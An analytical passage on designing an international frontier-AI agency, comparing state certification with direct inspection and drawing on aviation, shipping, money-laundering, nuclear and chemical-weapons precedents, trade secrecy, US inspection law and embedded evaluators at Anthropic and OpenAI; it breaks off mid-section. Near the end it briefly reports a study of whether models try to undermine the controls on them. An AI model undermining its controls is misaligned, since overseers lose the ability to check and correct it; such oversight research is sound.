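Advocates of direct oversight argue that so few people build frontier AI that watching them directly would be simpler than building a capable regulator in every country. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors that six developers had listed for leading models. After allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimated that the top AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier work.

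But the field may not stay small. OpenAI's 2023 post noted that costs were falling every year and that the number of groups building superintelligence was rising rapidly. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the operations needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, in a little over four years, 16 H100s could take a week to train a model that matches one trained with 10²⁴ operations today. They propose banning research that makes training more efficient. The agency would then have to monitor researchers as well as companies, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

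A second argument is that only a few companies make the necessary hardware. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print them. Large data centres are also hard to hide if they have 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be very hard. Their treaty would still require states to find every cluster with more than 16 chips.

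The concentration of AI hardware is also a weak reason to prefer direct oversight, because the agency that Trager and colleagues propose, which would certify states, could use chip records too.

A single agency could hold every developer to the same standard. If the agency certified states instead, one national regulator might interpret an international rule more leniently than another, giving developers a reason to move to the more lenient country. But no safety test is good enough to apply everywhere. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording an evaluation's prompts can significantly change the results, and that the UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. If a central agency adopted a bad test, it would make the same mistake in every country, whereas separate regulators might notice one another's errors.

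The MIRI treaty partly avoids this problem by counting operations and listing permitted methods. Those rules are easier to apply uniformly, but they are crude measures of danger. The treaty would also give foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states may see this as unfair.

The most persuasive argument for inspecting developers directly is that governments competing over AI may go easy on their national champions, and their rivals have little reason to trust their assurances. Scher and colleagues expect the US to assume that China is hiding chips, and China to assume the same of the US. Resident inspectors would let each side see for itself. Auditors who certify states would find it harder to provide that assurance, because they would visit only occasionally and rely heavily on the national regulator's files.

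Yet an international agency can also favour some developers over others. In the Montreal case, the two people who can refuse the run come from the countries that lead the field, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both governments. An American or Chinese inspector could delay a foreign competitor on the pretext of caution. The 15-member council in the earlier draft would spread that influence more widely, although the Security Council's permanent members would still hold a third of the seats. Under either version, the Canadian government could protect a national champion by imposing only a token fine.

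## What existing agencies show about auditing states and inspecting sites

Five international agencies already do work that an AI agency might copy. ICAO examines how governments oversee aviation. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) does the same for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) for controls on money laundering. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) send inspectors to individual sites, many of which belong to private companies.

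| Agency | Whom it examines | How often | What it publishes | Who penalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | National aviation authorities | No fixed interval; it chooses by risk | Each country's scores | Other states, by restricting the country's airlines |
| IMO | National shipping authorities | At least every seven years | Anonymised findings; a state may release its own report | Port authorities, by inspecting or detaining ships |
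| FATF | A country's laws, supervisors and courts | About every ten years until recently, now every six | Full reports with ratings | Other governments, banks and investors |
| IAEA | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | From constant camera monitoring to occasional visits | Yearly conclusions for groups of states | Its board and the UN Security Council |
| OPCW | Weapons sites and chemical plants | Depends on the chemicals at the site | Totals, with site results kept confidential | Member states, by suspending a state's rights; the UN in grave cases |

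None of the five agencies can fine a company or shut a plant. They depend on governments, and sometimes on banks or customers, to act on what they find.

### How ICAO scores a country

ICAO began auditing states in 1999, after accidents had risen during the late 1980s and the 1990s. Its auditors work from a standard list of questions, which had 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. They ask, for example, whether the law lets inspectors examine aircraft, whether the state trains those inspectors and whether it makes airlines fix the faults inspectors find. A state's score is the percentage of relevant questions on which the auditors saw enough evidence of compliance. Anyone can compare states' scores in the *Safety Audit Results* on ICAO's website.

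Governments have found it easier to write rules than to apply them. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, the global average audit score rose from 62% to 69% between 2014 and 2024. Scores for laws, regulations, institutions, staff and technical guidance rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while scores for licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems rose by an average of 3.7 points. In West and Central Africa, the score for primary legislation reached 83%, but the score for resolving safety problems was 36%. If an AI agency reduced its audit to one percentage, it could certify a state that had excellent laws but seldom enforced them, which a separate pass mark for enforcement would prevent.

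Countries can also do worse on a later audit. ICAO compared 89 pairs of successive audits and found that scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO takes the overall gain of about five points as a sign that auditing helps, which may be right, but more than two in five of the countries did worse the second time. Nigeria's score did rise, from 70% in 2023 to 91% in April 2026, after the country had worked through a corrective plan, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*.

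ICAO audits states infrequently. From 2022 to 2024 it carried out 97 activities, including workshops and document reviews, and postponed ten at the states' request. In 2025 it carried out 20 and postponed seven, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). At the 2025 pace, reaching all 193 members would take almost ten years, even if every activity were a full audit. Six members, including Somalia and Yemen, had never been audited by the end of 2024. ICAO's new head of monitoring sees a need to explore time limits for old results, but ICAO has not decided to introduce any.

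Aviation regulators can tolerate a long gap between audits because airliners change slowly, but AI regulators probably could not. Ten years ago OpenAI had not yet built its first GPT model, so an audit from that time would be no use in judging how a state oversees frontier developers today.

State audits can also miss serious problems. In June 2020, after an airliner crashed in Karachi, Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilots held suspect licences. Pakistan's own investigators had uncovered the problem. The EU suspended the national airline's flights, the US downgraded the country's safety rating, and ICAO raised a significant safety concern about its licensing. The Pakistani authorities later cleared many of the pilots, but the episode still counts against state audits because ICAO's auditors check pilot licensing.

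### The US aviation authority's second opinion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. It places countries whose regulators do in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot start new services to the US, but those already flying there can usually keep their existing routes under closer checks.

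The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021, which prevented Mexican airlines from adding US routes while their American competitors still could. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its earlier rating in September 2023. The FAA did not have to show that any particular Mexican airline was unsafe because, as Trager and colleagues note, the programme rates a country's ability to supervise its airlines.

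That makes the penalty simple to apply, but it hurts well-run airlines along with careless ones. Under jurisdictional certification, a cautious AI developer in a badly regulated state would likewise lose foreign customers. The pressure also depends on the size of the sanctioning country's market. Losing new routes to the US is expensive, whereas most airlines would lose little from the same sanction by a country of two million people.

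### What the accident figures measure

The fall in fatal air accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, which has been offered as evidence for ICAO, is a poor test of state audits. Governments agreed to create ICAO in 1944, but it did not audit anyone until 1999, so the comparison includes 55 years without audits. It also ignores the enormous growth in flying, and so understates the improvement in safety. The 2019 figure varies by source. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data Show 2019 Was 7th Safest Year in Commercial Aviation* (2020) gives 20 fatal airliner accidents.

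A fairer comparison would start when the audits did. The Aviation Safety Network, which compiles accident records, counted 43 fatal accidents in 1999 on roughly 19 million flights, according to Statista. In 2019 there were 20 fatal accidents on about twice as many flights, so the risk per flight had fallen by about 77%.

This is a large improvement, but much else changed in those twenty years. Airlines retired older jets and fitted equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. ICAO itself credits both the audits and other causes, including better technology. Its report also compares actual accidents with the far larger number that would have occurred if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level of 1975–1999, but there is no reason to think the rate would have stayed there without audits. To isolate the audits' effect, one would have to check whether safety improved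 more in countries whose oversight improved more.

Different organizations can disagree about whether fatal accidents rose or fell in a given year. ICAO counted ten in 2024 and four in 2025, according to figures quoted in Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025*. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted seven in 2024 and eight in 2025 (InTravel Report, 2026). The two bodies presumably include different flights and events. Longer averages are more informative, and IATA's five-year average improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

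An AI agency would have much less evidence for judging whether its audits worked, because nobody keeps an agreed count or rate of serious AI accidents, and the disasters that most worry its proponents have not happened. It could report how many states had passed its audit, but it could not show that the audits had made anyone safer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor, and the pilots could not regain control.

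The FAA approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX under US rules that let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the aircraft's crashes as a warning against relying too heavily on a manufacturer to certify itself, especially when commercial pressure is high.

Other countries had relied on that approval. The 1944 convention requires ICAO's members to recognise one another's certificates of airworthiness if the standards behind them meet ICAO's minimum. Foreign regulators may review a new design themselves, but they usually focus on a few points and accept the rest of the home regulator's work. Jurisdictional certification would create similar reliance in AI, because if a certified state approved a model, other members would normally let it in without repeating the tests.

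An ICAO audit was unlikely to catch the mistake. Its auditors check whether a country has qualified staff and sound procedures for approving aircraft, and the FAA had both. They do not examine an aircraft's flight-control software. States score highest on airworthiness, averaging 82.5% globally. A regulator can therefore do well in a system audit and still make a terrible decision about one product. AI auditors could reduce this risk by picking a few models that the national regulator had approved and having outside specialists redo each model's safety assessment from scratch.

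Direct oversight would not necessarily have worked better. The FAA oversaw Boeing directly, with legal powers over the company and access to its factories, and still came to depend on Boeing's engineers. An international agency with few specialists of its own would also be tempted to rely on the engineers of the AI developers it oversaw.

A single world licence could also have kept the aircraft flying for longer. After the second crash, China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the EU followed on 12 March, and the FAA waited until 13 March. Separate regulators had spread the original error by trusting the FAA, but they could still ground the aircraft without its agreement. If one agency had held that power for all states, they might have had to wait for it to admit its mistake.

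Congress responded in 2020 with a law limiting self-certification of safety-critical systems and giving whistleblowers more protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that AI auditors must be independent of the companies they examine. The outside auditors that US developers have promised to hire would have a conflict of interest of their own if the developers could choose, pay and dismiss them.

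### Shipping audits and port inspections

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits how well states carry out their duties towards ships that fly their flag, visit their ports or pass along their coasts. These audits became compulsory in 2016. The IMO removes countries' names from the findings it publishes, so outsiders cannot easily tell which states did badly.

Port authorities supply much of the pressure on states to meet shipping standards. Trager and colleagues point out that port authorities can detain a ship or turn it away if its flag state falls short of important standards, and that a ship may face extra inspections and delays merely for having called at a non-compliant port. European and Canadian port authorities also rank flags by how often ships flying them fail inspections. Defects such as broken lifeboats may thus show that a state's shipping authority is lax, even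 if the state looks compliant on paper.

In the AI equivalent, importing states would test some foreign models themselves, whatever certificate the home state held. This would cost more than accepting the certificate, but it would give the agency evidence that did not come from the government under audit.

Shipping also shows how a state can pass responsibility for inspections to a private organisation. In November 2002 the oil tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. It flew the flag of the Bahamas, which relied on a private American organisation to survey the ship, and the surveyors had passed it earlier that year. In 2003 IMO members approved a voluntary audit scheme, which later became compulsory.

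Audits of states cannot do much about ships that belong to no real registry. Some tankers that carry sanctioned oil sail under false flags, so the country they claim to be registered in has no record of them. A secret data centre would pose the same problem for an AI agency, because a state with a good regulator and complete records of its other sites might still have no record of that one.

### Money laundering and the grey list

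FATF has 39 members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards through FATF or its regional partners. Officials from other countries usually evaluate each jurisdiction, judging whether its laws meet FATF's 40 recommendations and, separately, whether its system produces the eleven outcomes that Trager and colleagues take as a model for AI.

Those two judgements give very different pictures. FATF (2022) reported that satisfactory implementation of its recommendations had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%. That figure measures laws and regulations. On results, FATF found:

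| What FATF examined | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Effective supervision of banks and other businesses | 10% |
| Adequate laws on who really owns companies | 52% |
| Substantial effectiveness in finding out who owns them | 9% |
| Low or moderate effectiveness in preventing money laundering in the private sector | 97% |

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) acknowledged that most countries still rarely prosecuted money laundering and recovered only a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds. It complained that many governments still took a "tick box" approach.

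The real gap may be somewhat smaller. FATF updated its ratings for laws when countries amended their laws, but its ratings for results came from the original evaluations, some of which were years old. The figures also cover only 120 of 205 jurisdictions. And FATF rewrote its recommendations in 2012, so the 36% and the 76% probably do not measure quite the same thing. Even so, countries clearly found it easier to pass laws than to get results from them.

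A state can also receive a good evaluation while people close to its government are evading the controls being evaluated. FATF published a generally favourable evaluation of Malaysia's defences against money laundering in 2015 and admitted the country as a member in February 2016. US prosecutors later alleged that officials and their associates had stolen more than $4.5 billion from 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund, mostly in the years before the report.

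FATF's main sanction is publicity. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list", agrees a plan with each of them and reviews their progress three times a year. It also keeps a stricter "black list" and asks its members to take measures against the countries on it. Banks can still do business with a grey-listed country, but they may ask its customers for more documents, charge them more or choose to stop serving them.

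Economists disagree about how much grey-listing costs a country. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that it reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. A 2017 study of cross-border bank flows by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no general penalty for listed countries. The effect is hard to isolate because countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that deter investors. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to adopt laws against terrorist financing, so the threat does seem to influence legislatures.

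FATF's grey list may not put equal pressure on every state. FATF's 2016 evaluation gave the US its lowest rating for transparency about company ownership, yet the US has never been on the list. Wealthy countries also tend to do better in the evaluations. Over 80% of FATF members showed a good understanding of their risks, compared with 19% of the countries that belonged only to its regional partners. An AI agency that followed the same pattern would mostly discipline states that have little AI to regulate.

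### Which treaties achieve their aims

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 studies that measured the effects of international treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Poirier and Hoffman's summary of the findings, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable benefit overall.

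In those five fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Procedures for oversight, transparency and complaints made no measurable difference. This suggests that an AI agency that only monitored and reported might achieve little, whether it monitored governments or data centres.

Trager and colleagues cite the study to support their plan, arguing that agreements with a trade component are more likely to work. That stretches the result a little, because the successful treaties were about trade or finance, whereas an AI treaty would use trade as a penalty for poor safety. The finding on enforcement supports the plan better, but governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case their intentions, rather than the penalties, would explain why those treaties worked.

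"No measurable benefit" can also mean that nobody has measured well. Poirier and Hoffman admit that researchers have studied many treaties too little to know whether they work. Security treaties are especially difficult to assess, since it is hard to count the bombs that states would have built without them. The study's six fields do not include aviation, and FATF's recommendations are not a treaty. The study therefore offers general guidance but little evidence on whether the particular agencies that AI proposals imitate have succeeded.

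The same study found that agreements negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not, and that larger groups of negotiators tended to produce weaker results. These findings favour starting an AI agency with a small group of states, as Trager and colleagues also suggest. The study also linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, among other harms. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and then face few consequences for ignoring them. A government could likewise join an AI agency for the credit and ignore its rules.

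### Nuclear inspectors start from the state's books

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. That averages more than two per facility each year, while ICAO audits a typical country perhaps once a decade.

Nuclear inspection begins with the government's own records. A state that has renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty must keep an account of its nuclear material and report it to the IAEA. Suppose its records show 400 sealed containers of uranium in a store. Inspectors count the containers, check that the seals are intact and measure a sample to confirm the contents. Cameras record the store between visits. The aim is to notice in time if enough material for a bomb goes missing. For plutonium, the IAEA puts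 that amount at 8 kilograms.

The chip register in the MIRI treaty would work in much the same way. Governments would supply the list, and inspectors would check it against the chips in the racks. So direct oversight would also require competent national authorities, though inspectors could discover the authorities' mistakes sooner than a visiting auditor would.

The IAEA system treats states very unequally. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the US, Russia, China, the UK and France) accept safeguards voluntarily, on civilian sites they choose to offer. The IAEA then chooses which of those sites to inspect. This unequal treatment makes some sense if the goal is to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. It would make little sense for frontier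 AI, where the states with the strongest claim to an exemption would be the ones with the most dangerous models.

Inspectors can also check every declared item correctly and still miss an entire weapons programme. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found the declared material accounted for. After the war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, partly in undeclared buildings at a complex they had been visiting. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared locations at short notice. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but joining is voluntary.

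Inspectors cannot stay where a government no longer wants them. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. The IAEA had reported the country to the Security Council before the test, but the Council did not prevent it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 verification arrangements from 33 arms control treaties. When a treaty had only two members, they nearly always inspected each other. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked the vehicles that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Almost half of the arrangements in treaties with more members used an international inspectorate. International inspectors were also eight or nine times as likely to use remote monitoring. The researchers recommend that AI verification likewise combine constant monitoring of computing with visits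 when something looks odd.

An AI agency would probably have trouble hiring staff. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The agency might have to rely on secondments or on people willing to take a very large pay cut. The Boeing case suggests that if it hired too few engineers, the companies' own engineers could end up doing the difficult parts of the assessment.

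### Chemical plants and managed access

The OPCW is the closest example of international inspectors entering ordinary private businesses. Each member state must have a national authority, which collects declarations from companies that make or use certain chemicals and helps the inspectors when they arrive. A factory making pesticide ingredients may have to declare its output even though it has nothing to do with weapons.

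The inspectorate has roughly 100 inspectors, so it rarely visits most plants. In 2019 it carried out 241 industry inspections. For plants in the lower-risk groups, the treaty allows at most eight inspections a year in a country with 100 declared sites, and no more than 20 in any country. Companies get several days' notice. These limits made the treaty acceptable to the chemical industry, and they suit a technology that changes slowly. But an AI developer could complete a training run and delete the evidence between two visits.

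The treaty has a much stronger instrument for suspected cheating, called a challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has used this power since the treaty came into force in 1997.

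Syria was an obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, which meant that the government had kept or rebuilt part of its programme. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but no state requested a challenge inspection. Russia had protected Syria at the Security Council, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments are reluctant to make a formal accusation when the suspect has a powerful ally. They therefore propose that unusual patterns of AI computing trigger an inspection automatically. Governments would not have to accuse anyone, but an agency would have to set the trigger carefully, because a weather forecast or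 a new product could also cause a sudden burst of computing.

The treaty's rules for challenge inspections also cover managed access, which lets inspectors look for a violation while the site protects unrelated secrets. The host state can remove sensitive papers from an office, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict laboratory tests to show only whether a banned or related chemical is present. If the site has many similar rooms, the inspectors can pick some at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, only named inspectors may enter a particular area.

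The host state must still help to settle the question. Suppose inspectors suspect that a pharmaceutical factory is making nerve agent. The company wants to keep the recipe for a new drug secret, so it covers the control panel that displays temperatures and quantities. The inspectors take a sample from the reactor and use an instrument that compares it with a library of weapons chemicals and reports any match. If the company also refuses the sample, the state must make every reasonable effort to offer other evidence, such as shipping records or access to the waste pipes. The inspectors report how much access they received, so a host that covers nearly everything may remain under suspicion. The IAEA's Additional Protocol allows a similar procedure at nuclear sites.

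Managed access works best when inspectors know what evidence would settle the matter, such as sarin in a sample. In an AI data centre, they could fairly easily count the running chips without seeing the model. To judge whether the model was dangerous, they might need to test it at length, examine how the developer had trained it or read its weights. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the same group of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The more certain inspectors wanted to be about which one it was, the more of the developer's secrets they would probably have to see.

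## Sovereignty and trade secrets under each design

A government deciding whether to join an AI agency would worry about leaked secrets and about giving up some sovereignty, the right to govern its own territory without outside interference.

### What a state would give up

An international AI agency could affect a state's sovereignty in at least four ways. Other countries might help write the state's laws. Foreign officials might enter its territory and its companies' buildings. They might learn things the government or a company wanted to keep private. Someone abroad might have the final say on whether a developer can train or release a model.

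The scores below are rough judgements of how much control a state would lose. A leading state, such as the US or China, has several frontier developers, and a small state has at most one. Direct oversight means that the agency can inspect and license developers.

| Control over | Leading state, certification | Leading state, direct oversight | Small state, certification | Small state, direct oversight |
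|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-making | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Entry to territory and premises | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Information | Low to medium | High | Low | Low to medium |
| The final decision | Low | High, unless it has a veto | Medium | High |

Both designs would require new national laws, so they are about equally demanding in that respect. A leading state could shape the rules during negotiations, while a small one would mostly have to accept what others had agreed. Trager and colleagues point out that certifying states would at least let each government choose its own regulatory system.

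Leading states care most about who enters their sites and what information outsiders get. Auditors who certify states would work mostly in the regulator's offices, but inspectors who certify developers would go into the data centres that hold the world's most valuable models. Small states have fewer such sites and usually fewer secrets.

Under certification, the national regulator would decide on each developer, and the agency would decide only whether the state kept its certificate. A country with a huge home market might manage without one. A small exporter probably couldn't, so its regulator's independence would be mainly formal. Under direct oversight, the agency could refuse a licence to a developer in either kind of country, though powerful states might negotiate a veto. In the later version of the MIRI treaty, the US and China can each block the council's decisions, but Canada cannot.

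A leading state therefore has much more to gain from choosing certification over direct oversight than a small state has.

### The argument from secrecy

Trager and colleagues object to international inspection of leading developers mainly because of leaks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors who examined a leading developer closely enough to judge its safety would learn valuable secrets.
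2. Leading AI states will not accept that.
3. If the agency audits the national regulator instead, the secrets stay at home.
4. So leading states could accept certification but not direct oversight.

The conclusion follows if the three statements before it are true. All three are partly true.

### What an inspector could learn

Inspectors might learn a developer's algorithms, methods of preparing training data, and hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). An engineer could remember some of this after going home, and hackers could steal any files the agency kept. Trager and colleagues conclude that if an international body scrutinised the most advanced companies, "proliferation through the monitoring process would be likely".

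They give the example of an algorithm that makes training ten times more efficient. A rival that learned it could train a similar model in the same time with a tenth of the chips. At the prices Scher gives, that would save at least $225 million in hardware on a run that would otherwise need ten thousand H100s.

Governments might also join the agency partly to look for such secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA this way.

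But inspectors who check only hardware pose much less risk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists things an outsider might verify, including how many AI chips a country is using, how much energy they consume and where they are. None of these would reveal a training algorithm. The board warns, though, that even a location or a total for computing capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. For example, a rival government that learned which building housed a country's largest cluster could target it for espionage.

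### What US law allows foreign inspectors to do

The US already admits international inspectors to private factories under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Congress set the terms in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer could turn away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. Signing a treaty does not exempt the government from this rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country take its constitutional limits on searches into account when it gives access for a challenge inspection.

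Under the 1998 Act, the US government first asks the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, the government must ask a judge for a warrant, which for a routine inspection is an administrative warrant. The government must show that the treaty covers the site and that the inspectorate selected it properly, but it doesn't have to suspect the owner of wrongdoing.

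The government needs a criminal search warrant to carry out a challenge inspection, which investigates suspected cheating, if the owner refuses. It must show probable cause and describe the place and the things it is looking for. Once a judge has authorised the inspection, obstructing it is illegal.

Congress also allowed the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception. It barred samples from leaving the US for analysis, and it allowed companies to sue the US government for damages if an international inspector discloses their confidential business information.

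Similar rules would hinder an AI agency looking for secret data centres. Suppose China suspects that a warehouse in Nevada contains 5,000 undeclared AI chips, because satellite pictures show new cooling equipment on the roof. The MIRI treaty would give the US 24 hours to admit inspectors. If the owner refused, American officials would have to persuade a judge within that time that the cooling equipment, plus any other evidence China was willing to disclose, amounted to probable cause. The judge might reasonably find this evidence too weak, since ordinary data centres also need cooling.

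Routine visits to declared sites would be easier. Congress could also make consent to inspection a condition of a federal licence to train large models, although a developer might challenge this in court. The president's power to refuse would be harder to get around. If Congress copied it into an AI law, a president could cite national security to keep inspectors out of the most advanced data centres, and the agency could inspect only the less important ones.

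Leading states may accept international inspectors. The US has allowed them into chemical plants for decades, but on terms that let it refuse entry to the places it most wants to protect.

### The regulator as a firewall

Certifying states is supposed to avoid these problems by putting the national regulator, which Trager and colleagues call a "firewall", between the developer and the agency. A developer would show its training methods to officials in its own country, and those officials would show the agency that they were enforcing the rules. The agency's staff would not need to see the methods.

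Auditors can do some parts of an audit without learning how a model works. For example, they can read a statute, count a regulator's engineers and check whether the regulator has ever fined anyone.

It would work less well for judging whether the regulator does its job properly. Suppose a regulator has approved 40 training runs and the auditors ask for four of the files. Each contains the developer's training plan and safety tests, so the regulator blacks out the technical pages. The auditors can still see that officials asked questions, waited for answers and signed the approval, but not whether the answers were any good. If the regulator had accepted an inadequate safety test, as the FAA accepted Boeing's flight-control software, the file would look much the same.

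The regulator could instead let two or three specialists read the complete files in a locked room, without taking copies. That would expose some secrets, though to fewer people and for less time than continuous inspection would. In the US, Congress would probably have to authorise even this, because federal officials who disclose trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime.

A firewall also has to withstand hackers. Trager and colleagues accept that national regulators may store information worth stealing, and that some countries' cybersecurity may be too weak to protect it. If the agency certifies states, how well a secret is protected could therefore depend on which country's regulator holds it.

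Writing the standards could also expose trade secrets. Trager and colleagues admit that the agency could write them best with full knowledge of the science, probably including the leading algorithms. An agency with that knowledge could leak it, even if none of its staff had ever entered a developer's office.

Compute thresholds have to fall as training becomes more efficient, but if a developer kept an improvement secret, the agency would not know to lower them. Trager and colleagues suggest a partial solution in which regulators could estimate efficiency from the compute a developer had used and its model's test scores, without seeing the algorithm. They also think that some standards, such as a test for whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, require little knowledge of trade secrets.

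Certification could not keep all frontier knowledge out of the agency, because the agency would need some of it to write standards. An agency with direct oversight would have to write standards too, so this is no reason to prefer inspection. The firewall would reduce leaks, perhaps by a lot, but it would also make the regulator's mistakes harder to find.

### Checking without seeing everything

Supporters of inspection argue that managed access could protect secrets, since it already lets chemical plants hide unrelated material from inspectors.

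The IAEA's handling of national intelligence offers another model. After the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear sites, the IAEA decided to consider intelligence from governments, which worried that sharing it would reveal their spies and methods. According to Trager and colleagues, the IAEA had staff sign nondisclosure agreements, limited the material to a few people, punished breaches and tightened its security. A government could also brief the director general privately. The IAEA kept its own ability to check what governments told it.

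An AI agency could treat a developer's secrets the same way. It could also let a state recommend a safety standard without explaining the technical reason, though other states might then find the recommendation less convincing. Trager and colleagues expect such procedures to help in some cases and leading states to withhold information in others.

A weakness of the comparison is that governments usually give the IAEA intelligence about other countries. The US had an obvious reason to tell inspectors about a suspected weapons site abroad, but it would have much less reason to tell an AI agency about an American company's best algorithm.

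Confidential computing, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, may allow some checks that reveal very little. This feature of the newest chips keeps data hidden while a program uses it. Suppose the agency has 500 unpublished questions about making pathogens. The developer supplies its model, the agency supplies the questions, and both sides read the code that will run the test. The chip then releases only the result, such as 12 correct answers. The agency does not see the model, and the developer cannot train the model to pass because it has not seen the questions.

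The board does not expect this protection to hold against every state's capabilities. The agency would also need proof that the developer had supplied the model it meant to use. A score reflects only what the test measures, so it is a poor substitute for talking to the engineers or reading their records.

Other methods reveal even less about the model:

| Method | What it could establish | Main difficulty |
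|---|---|---|
| Power meters and network monitors that detect tampering | How hard a group of chips is working and how much data they exchange | Cannot show what the chips are computing |
| New chips with built-in verification | Almost any property of a training run | Experts' estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible |
| A neutral data centre that rival states build and guard together | Results that both sides can trust, without revealing national secrets | Rivals must agree on the site, the hardware and the guards |

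The power meters and network monitors are the closest to practical use, and they would suit a treaty that limits computing. The built-in verification would weaken the secrecy argument most, since inspectors could confirm a developer's compliance without learning how it trained the model. But some experts think nobody can build chips that do this, so a government negotiating in 2026 can't count on them.

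### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two leading developers opened some of their internal work to outsiders. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a US nonprofit that tests frontier models. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it might help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this unpublished information and report their conclusions.

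METR's six-person team has equipment from Anthropic and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto its reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). The terms were stricter for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have blocked that review entirely, although it redacted nothing.

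OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In September, Sam Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to that. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends and for any further access they request.

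Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project that will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

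The terms for publication differ:

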